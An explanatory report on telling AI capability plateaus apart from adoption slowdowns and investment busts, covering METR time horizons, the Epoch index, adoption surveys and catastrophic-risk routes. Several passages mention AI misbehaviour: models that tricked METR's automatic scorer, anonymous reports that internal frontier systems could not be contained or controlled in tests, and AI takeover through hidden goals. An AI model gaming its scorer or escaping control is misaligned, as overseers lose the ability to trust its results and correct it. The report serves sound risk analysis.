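# AI capability plateaus, adoption slowdowns and investment busts: how they differ and what each means for catastrophic risk

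## Three different slowdowns and why they get mixed up

Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 14% on November 20, 2026 (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). The same day, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. He had found the proof working with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof-checking software, certified the proof as correct.

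AI can slow down in at least three ways. In a capability plateau, the best systems improve very little or not at all for a sustained period. In an adoption slowdown, people and organisations start using AI, or come to rely on it, more slowly than its capabilities would allow. In an investment bust, AI companies face a large and lasting fall in their share prices and available funding. In public debate, people often treat evidence of one as evidence of another. This confusion matters most in the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because someone who hears that the AI boom is over may well conclude that the danger is over too.

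Part of the confusion comes from vague words. In mid-November 2026 Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US central bank, said that its staff were modelling three futures for AI in the economy, one of them a disappointing payoff that drags down share prices, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). The payoff could disappoint because models stop improving, because companies do little with them, or because competition pushes prices so low that developers earn next to nothing from models that everybody uses. Share prices would fall in each case, so an observer could not tell from the fall alone which had happened.

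### Four quantities and the chain between them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers, using a great deal of data, until the model does well at its task. Training takes computing power ("compute"), and so does inference, which is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job. R&D compute is the compute a developer uses to train models and run research experiments rather than to serve customers. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back.

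*Frontier capability* is what the most capable AI systems can do, whether or not their developers have released them. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and with time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of seven months for this horizon on software tasks. Outsiders can test only the systems that developers let them use, so frontier capability may be higher than public results show.

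*Adoption*, or diffusion, is the spread of AI into use. Surveys and user counts show how many people and firms use AI, but how heavily they use it is harder to measure. A firm whose staff open a chatbot once a month and a firm that runs its accounts through one both count as users. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a planning aid for officials, lists adoption as a separate uncertainty, which includes how much autonomy people will grant to AI and whether the public will trust it.

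*Revenue* is what customers pay AI companies. Companies report it quarterly or as an annualised figure, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It can lag far behind adoption because many people use AI for free.

*Investment* covers both share prices and capital spending, which behave differently. Share prices reflect what buyers will pay today for profits they expect later. Capital spending is what companies spend on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres.

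People usually picture AI capability, adoption and investment as a loop. Investment buys computing power, which raises capability, which attracts users, who bring revenue, which attracts more investment. This happens often enough that people are tempted to rely on it, but each step takes time and any of them can fail.

Investment adds computing power only after somebody has built a data centre and found electricity for it. Politics can interfere with construction. Bomey reports that voters in the November 2026 US midterm elections overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres. The delay between investment and computing power also protects developers for a while when new funding stops. Leicht's essay *Bubble Politics*, which followed OpenAI's release of its GPT-5 model in 2025, argues that backers had already committed most of the funding for the next few years of construction, so a crash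 would not stop progress. Leicht gives no figures for this judgement about contracts, and it gets weaker as the committed money is spent.

The link between computing power and capability rests on "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as their parameters, training data and training compute grow. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute behind frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. They also stress that the laws are trends in past data, which may not continue. More compute could one day improve models very little. Capability can also rise without extra compute if researchers find better methods.

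People will use a capable model only if they can fit it into their work, which may mean reorganising jobs, checking output and deciding who is responsible for mistakes. Developers then earn revenue only to the extent that they can charge those users. Economists use the term "value capture" for the share of a technology's benefit that its makers keep as revenue and profit. If a free open-weight model does the job nearly as well, that share may be small even when the benefit is huge.

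The last link, from revenue back to investment, depends on expectations and can act within hours. On December 4, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Investors presumably thought OpenAI would buy fewer chips if it had less money, though a company can miss its targets while its revenue grows. The OpenAI news can't account for the whole drop, since a separate report that day said Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing.

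Leicht gives a more general reason why this link is loose. Investors can't invest in "AI being a big deal" as such, so they buy chips, data centres and shares in particular companies, all of which track AI progress imperfectly. In Leicht's view, the stock market overreacted to R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and underreacted to OpenAI's o-series, which improved results by spending more compute on inference. Investors have also made bets that can't all succeed. If model developers keep most of the revenue, the firms that build products on their models lose out, and vice versa. Investors have put money into both, so some of them will lose it even if AI succeeds completely.

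### Slower growth, plateaus and ceilings

AI progress can slow sharply and still produce far more capable systems. If time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 116-fold in four years. If the doubling time stretches to fourteen months, the horizon still grows about elevenfold over the same period, enough to turn a one-day horizon into one of more than two working weeks.

The OECD paper distinguishes the two cases. In its "progress slows" scenario, the best systems keep improving incrementally to 2030. In "progress stalls", their capabilities stay largely unchanged, while existing capabilities continue to spread and companies keep building applications on them. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out either scenario, or the two faster ones they describe, and attached no probabilities. Their evidence ends in October 2025, and their stall scenario holds AI at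 roughly the level of that time, when systems could handle tasks that take some hours but relied heavily on human help. A plateau that began after the Riemann proof would leave AI considerably more capable than that.

A single disappointing product is weaker evidence than either. Leicht recalls policymakers asking whether GPT-5 was a flop and what that meant for AI. Leicht thought OpenAI had chosen to give its best-known name to a better product rather than to a leap in capability. If so, that was a commercial decision, and it doesn't show what the company's researchers could build.

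A permanent ceiling is a much stronger claim than a plateau, because it requires a barrier that more money, time and ingenuity will not overcome. One possible barrier is that current systems may work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and by interpolating between things they have seen, though the OECD paper reports that this is disputed. If they do work this way, they might need a different kind of reasoning to go further at reasonable cost. Even that would be a ceiling for only one method, and researchers might find another. Two flat years on a chart would not show whether progress had stopped permanently or would later resume.

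A similar mistake with investment is to treat a fall in share prices as a fall in spending. Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, 2026, yet in the same week as the 14% drop, the company reported runaway demand for its chips and raised its revenue outlook for 2027. According to Bomey, investors were also reacting to tightening credit and to a scandal around the company's chief executive, who had just left. Neither is evidence about what AI models can do. A full bust requires share prices and available money to fall together and stay down.

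| Slowdown | What stops | What continues | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | Improvement in the best systems | Spread of existing systems; new products; catching up by weaker developers | Flat results on hard tests and flat time horizons, including for unreleased models |
| Adoption slowdown | The spread or deepening of use | Research at the frontier; heavy use by a minority | Business surveys, user counts, the share of work that people hand to AI |
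| Investment bust | Easy funding and, after a delay, much new construction | Use of existing models and data centres; projects with funding in place | Lasting falls in share prices, dearer credit, cuts to capital spending |

### Why a slowdown may leave the danger in place

Writers on catastrophic risk from AI worry about several things. *Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause serious harm, for instance by getting its help to make a biological weapon. *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining decisive control over society against people's will, which could happen if developers build very capable systems whose goals conflict with human ones. *Racing* means developers or states cutting safety to stay ahead of rivals. It is dangerous largely because it makes the other two more likely, since a hurried company may skip the tests that would have caught a dangerous ability or a hidden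 goal.

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, uses a finer division, with six types. Five depend on what a technology's creators intended and whether it serves those intentions. The sixth covers harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible, so a catastrophe could happen without a malicious actor or even a single careless company causing it.

Having several routes to catastrophe makes the overall risk harder to dismiss. If three independent routes each carried an illustrative 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one led there would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Closing one route completely would still leave 19%. The real routes are not independent, since racing makes the others more likely, but the argument only requires that closing one route does not close the rest. Showing that AI takeover is far-fetched, for example, does not address the risk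 from a terrorist with a capable model.

Every route to catastrophe requires AI with some minimum level of capability. A capability plateau therefore blocks every route only if capability stops rising below the lowest of those levels. If existing systems have already passed that level, no later plateau can block every route.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive AI, two of which are plateaus. In the "cultural plateau", humanity bans research into AI powerful enough to destroy it. In the "technical plateau", the kind that matters here, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming "extremely powerful", which they define as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. By definition, then, AI on this plateau is too weak to pose that threat. The plateau also has to last, and they have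 a few thousand years in mind. An ordinary plateau, the kind that a few years of flat test scores might reveal, could begin after AI has gained those capabilities, and it could end much sooner.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that we will get the safe kind of plateau. One of their reasons is that AI systems of roughly human-level intelligence could pose an existential threat. If so, a plateau at about the human level would disprove the more extravagant forecasts without removing the danger. Whether a plateau is safe also depends on which harms count. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy. An event that killed millions would fall short of that but would probably take less capability to cause, so only a lower plateau would prevent it.

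Comparing *C* with *T* is a simplification, because capability is not really one number. A system can be excellent at mathematics and poor at running a long operation in the physical world, and each route to catastrophe needs a different mix of skills. Misuse probably needs the least from the AI, since a human supplies the goal and can fill in where the AI fails. A takeover would require more. So a plateau could plausibly prevent a takeover while leaving misuse possible, and preventing a takeover would still be very valuable.

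Slow adoption offers weaker protection, because it describes what most people and firms do. An insurance company's reluctance to let AI handle claims doesn't stop a criminal from using it. Developers can also run their most capable systems in-house, where customers' reluctance has no direct effect. Leicht counts this among the more serious risks that a focus on products tends to hide. Slow adoption does help where the danger comes from giving AI too much authority over too many things. Institutions that have kept people in charge of power grids and payments have less control to take back if something goes wrong.

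An investment bust does not erase models already trained or remove open-weight models from the people who hold copies. Over a longer period it could matter much more, by leaving developers with too little R&D compute to advance capability as far as they otherwise would have. This would block a given route to catastrophe only if the shortage began before capability reached the level required for that route, and then lasted.

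## How to tell whether frontier capability has stalled

People who argue about a plateau usually cite time horizon, a metric measured and published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it is hard to tell from an ordinary benchmark score what a system can do in practice.

### How METR measures time horizon

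The set of tasks METR used until late 2026 has more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the successful times to get each task's length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and relies on estimates.

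The AI model then attempts the same tasks six times each, with software that lets it use tools. Staff look for runs in which the model tricked the automatic scorer instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

To turn the results into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

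P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same at 80%.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points put β at about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

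A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. It doesn't mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for two hours. The people METR times start each task without context, like a new hire, and METR found that AI does worse on messier work than on METR's clean, checkable tasks.

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the time horizons of frontier models against their release dates and fitting an exponential trend. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so the choice of tasks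 affects the trend as well as the horizons themselves.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again on November 20, 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold when the doubling time was seven months.

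### When the hard tasks run out

METR can accurately estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the model fails a good number of tasks. If it passes nearly all of them, that length lies beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. The human completion times for those tasks are also more often guesses.

This had already happened by early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR, where Cotra works, later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update therefore added tasks that take people far longer. Without them, METR could not have distinguished a one-week horizon from a two-week one, and someone reading the chart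 might have mistaken the limits of the tasks for a plateau.

Uneven difficulty along the time-horizon scale may also explain part of a change of pace on the chart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

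We also can't predict where growth will end from the shape of the curve so far, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential before it starts to flatten. METR decided against fitting an S-shaped curve to its trend because it had seen no slowing, and because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizon mostly concerns software. The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend because, as Epoch AI notes, models tend to reach the top score within one to three years.

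The index avoids this problem by linking benchmarks through models that have taken more than one. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new model both took a hard test. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the hard test is. Epoch AI can then place all three models on one scale, even though the old and new ones never took the same test. Epoch AI also fits a logistic curve for each benchmark, which gives the expected score at each index value. Where the curve is steep, a small rise in the index takes models from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it.

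Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The frontier therefore rose about 16 points in the thirteen months after GPT-5. On software engineering alone, however, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so someone who tracked only that skill would have seen the new leader score below an older model.

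Linking benchmarks helps only while some of them are still hard, and it doesn't make the units equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that a small increase in a score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. This is a serious problem for the claim that progress is slowing, which depends on comparing the sizes of gains. It is less serious for the claim that progress has stopped, because if the best models are no better than last year's, changing the scale won't show an improvement.

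### How a false plateau appears

The simplest cause of an apparent stall is a saturated benchmark, one on which the best models already score close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A successor could be far better at mathematics but gain at most 2.4 points on those versions of FrontierMath, which would look almost flat on a chart.

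Something similar happens to people who use AI mainly to chat. A good model already answers most everyday questions well, so they don't notice an improvement in its successor, even if the new model can do a week's programming and the old one could do only an afternoon's. Many people found GPT-5 underwhelming in August 2025, and ryan_greenblatt saw no very large jump in it, but the time horizon was doubling faster that year than its historical average.

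A developer may also build a release to be cheap or convenient. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on groups of simple questions and measured how often a model got every question in a group right every time. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%, while GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model with the same generation number, scored 25.6%. A single model's score can also vary with how much reasoning its developer lets it do before answering. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on mathematical and algorithmic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A company that lowered the default effort to save money could make its product worse without losing any capability in the lab.

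A strong model that its developer keeps private is the hardest case to detect from outside. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources to report on internal debates at the two companies. According to a summary of that report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026), the sources described internal systems far more capable than anything either company has released, and said some were impossible to contain or control even during internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful ones. Neither company has announced a plan.

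These are anonymous judgements, so they don't measure how large the gap is. But they show how progress in public models could stall without a technical plateau. If both companies kept their next models in-house, METR's public chart would go flat even though research continued.

Outsiders have had one detailed look inside a frontier developer, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR drew on non-public information and published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The estimate drew partly on a 1.9-fold acceleration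 in Anthropic's benchmark scores, though METR was uncertain about its cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). These findings point away from a plateau, but readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

### How a real weakness can stay hidden

Impressive results can also hide a lack of progress. Most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do at least some of the time. Kelly and colleagues tried to measure what a model can do every time. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered each question six times.

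If a model gets a question right in five of its six attempts, its accuracy on a single try is 83%. If we draw four of the six attempts at random, at least one must be right, so its ceiling is 100%. The chance that all four are right is only one in three. Kelly and colleagues' main floor score is stricter, because it requires four correct attempts on each of the four questions in a family.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one success per family | Every attempt right across a family |
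|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 100% | 49.7% |

The ceiling column is useless for comparing these models because nearly all of them are at the top of it. The floor column shows large differences, including a 24-point rise from Claude Fable 5.1 to its successor. Looking only at ceilings would hide both the older model's weakness and the newer one's improvement.

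Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had gotten wrong, so the failure rates don't show how often AI fails in ordinary use. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the questions written first for each family. The results still matter for long tasks, because a system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time.

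Judgement may be another weak spot. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other skills may not have sped up as much. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two ranked highest on its index.

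Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues this most forcefully, using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. Naam's extrapolation from METR's chart and the Epoch index gives a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal tasks, which implies an internal horizon of about twelve minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predicted.

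This is good evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, which METR itself warns against. It is weaker evidence of a plateau, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from index scores, not a METR measurement, four months is a short period, and Naam complains that the internal horizon grew slowly, not that it stopped growing.

### Evidence from late 2026

Unsolved problems make useful tests because their answers can't be in a model's training data. The Riemann proof, the most striking case, shows that AI's mathematical ability had not levelled off below research level. It is less helpful for measuring the pace of progress, because it is a single success, achieved with a human collaborator, in a field where checkable answers help training most.

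Results in computer security give a better before-and-after comparison. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both models broke into this one without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026.

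The institute had hardened the Zero Energy network and left no deliberate way in. But it had also switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that these models could break into a well-run company whose security staff are watching. It still shows a large gain in skill within months, although the setup error makes the gain's exact size harder to determine. The range is now close to saturated too, so the institute will need a harder one to detect the next gain.

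### How long is long enough?

Suppose time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and any reading can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If one model's reading is twice its true horizon and a later model's reading is half its true horizon, the true horizon could have risen fourfold even though the two readings are equal. A fourfold rise is two doublings, or fourteen months of growth. Measurement error alone could therefore explain flat readings for up to about fourteen months, but not longer.

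Ruling out a continued trend takes 2 × D × log₂E months, where D is the doubling time in months and E is the error factor. At the late-2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, an error factor of 2 gives a wait of about seven months. Poor measurement lengthens the wait. With a confidence interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, the true value could rise more than twelvefold between two equal readings. Ruling out the old trend of doubling every seven months would then take about 25 months.

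Some errors matter less than this suggests, because an error that inflates every reading equally doesn't change the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The fourteen-month wait is therefore cautious if METR keeps using the same tasks, and more realistic if it changes them along the way.

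Fourteen flat months would show that the old trend had broken, but growth might be continuing at a slower pace. If the doubling time had stretched to fourteen months, the true horizon would have doubled in that time, and the same measurement error could easily hide it. Ruling out that slower growth too would take about 28 flat months.

### A test for a real plateau

A claim that frontier capability has stalled deserves belief if it meets four conditions:

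1. The tests still have room at the top. The best models fail a fair share of the hardest tasks, and somebody has checked that those tasks are possible.
2. Results have stayed flat for longer than measurement error can explain. That means at least fourteen months against a seven-month trend, or seven against the late-2026 pace, and longer where the confidence intervals are wide.
3. The results cover the strongest models of every leading developer, running at full effort and including unreleased ones. An outside evaluator with access to those models confirms them.
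4. Progress has stopped on several kinds of work, including tasks that need judgement and easy tasks that need perfect reliability, and models have stopped solving problems that were beyond their predecessors.

Outsiders often won't be able to check the third condition. If the other three hold only for public models, they can safely conclude only that released capability has stalled. The next question is whether developers are holding stronger models back. In December 2026 even the public measures are still rising, so that question doesn't arise.

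## Why adoption can be slow while capability rises

In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25% of US businesses with employees said they had used AI, according to Census Bureau figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A year earlier the share was about 17%. Frontier capability rose much faster over the same year.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that we should expect such a gap in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses that their case doesn't depend on capabilities stalling. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won them new readers, because a single weak release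 or breakthrough wouldn't show whether their view is right.

### From a model to reorganised work

In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan divides the path from a technical advance to an economic effect into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Companies build products on it, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Benchmarks measure only the first stage. Researchers need experiments to find out whether a product helps its users, surveys to see who uses it, and economic statistics to detect the last stage.

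Reliability is the main obstacle to turning a model into a useful product. AI can pass the bar exam but, as Narayanan notes, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. When a tool makes mistakes, somebody has to check its output. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes and checking the AI's attempt takes *c* minutes. With probability *q* the attempt is useless, and the person has to do the task from scratch. Using AI then takes *c* + *qT* minutes on average, which saves time only if *c* is less than (1 − *q*)*T*. For a one-hour task with a 30% failure rate, checking has to take less than 42 minutes. A lawyer who must look up every case in a brief could easily need longer.

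Liability can force people to check an AI tool's output, however good the tool is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing the decision itself to AI.

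Data access is another obstacle. Developers trained early chatbots largely on text from the internet, which doesn't describe how a particular hospital schedules its operations. Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing, so people must use it before it is very good. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

Users also need time to learn what a tool can do. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. That share rose sharply with GPT-5 because of a change to the product, which began choosing the model automatically.

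The last stage can be the slowest, because it often requires many people to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although its drawbacks are obvious. Within an organisation, AI often speeds up a step that wasn't the bottleneck. If a building permit takes 100 days and drafting takes ten of them, AI that drafts instantly can shorten the process by at most 10%. The remaining 90 days go on inspections, consultations and signatures, many of which the law requires.

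A job can outlast predictions that AI will do its tasks better than people, perhaps because the job is more than those tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that the profession is now forecast to grow for decades, apparently not because of any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

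Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that better models won't overcome the barriers to adoption. Their argument is convincing for laws and licences but less so for reliability, since a better model lowers *q* in the calculation above. *Humanity's First Exam* found that the newest models are already much more consistent on simple questions than those released a few months earlier. A capable enough agent might also work through the software and procedures a firm already has, so the firm would have less to redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

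### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

Factory electrification is the classic case of a better technology that took decades to produce large gains. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft that drove each machine by a belt, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some energy but changed little else. The large gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

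Owners had sensible reasons to wait, since they had already paid for their steam plants and few engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory. Electric motors supplied 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929, according to *The Installation Trap*, an essay on this history. Productivity growth in manufacturing barely changed over the first twenty years, then reached 5.3% a year in the decade after 1919, measured as output relative to labour and capital combined. Most of the switch to electric power therefore came before the surge in productivity.

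Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", an observation that became known as Solow's paradox. US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s and slowed again about a decade later.

Part of the explanation may be how economists measure productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts a technology like AI also has to invest in training, new procedures and better-organised data. Official statistics count the labour that goes into this work but miss most of what it produces.

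If a firm has 100 people who each make one unit a day, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work, output drops to 90 units a day and measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm is building something valuable. If the redesign then makes everyone 20% more productive and the ten return to their old jobs, output rises to 120 units, a third above the low point. Part of that rise is the return on the redesign work, which nobody counted as investment. Measured productivity therefore understates progress at first and overstates it later, following a J-shaped curve.

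A technology that never raised productivity would produce the same dip, so a poor productivity figure is not evidence of a coming boom. Firms that have reorganised around the technology and gained from it would be better evidence. The comparison with electricity is also limited, because factory owners had to replace buildings and machines, while AI reaches people through devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but they write that "deployment is not diffusion". AI will probably avoid much of the physical delay that electricity faced, but firms will probably still have to reorganise to benefit from it.

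### How fast firms are taking up AI

The Census Bureau runs the best regular survey of AI use by US firms. Every two weeks it sends questions to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The survey asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

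An executive order then required the Bureau to reword the question, which now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that people formerly called this AI. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name has made no obvious difference so far.

An earlier change had a much larger effect. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share rose under that wording from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. When the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, the figure jumped to about 18%, almost entirely because of the new wording.

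The older series had also shown a false slowdown. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which AI use at firms with 250 or more employees appeared to be falling. Willison updated the chart a year later. Under the new wording, use at these firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, averaged over six surveys. Because large firms use AI more, the share of workers employed at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

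Firms have become good at predicting their own AI use. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months but it grew by 14%. The accuracy of the later forecast suggests that models released in early 2026 did not greatly change what most firms did in those months.

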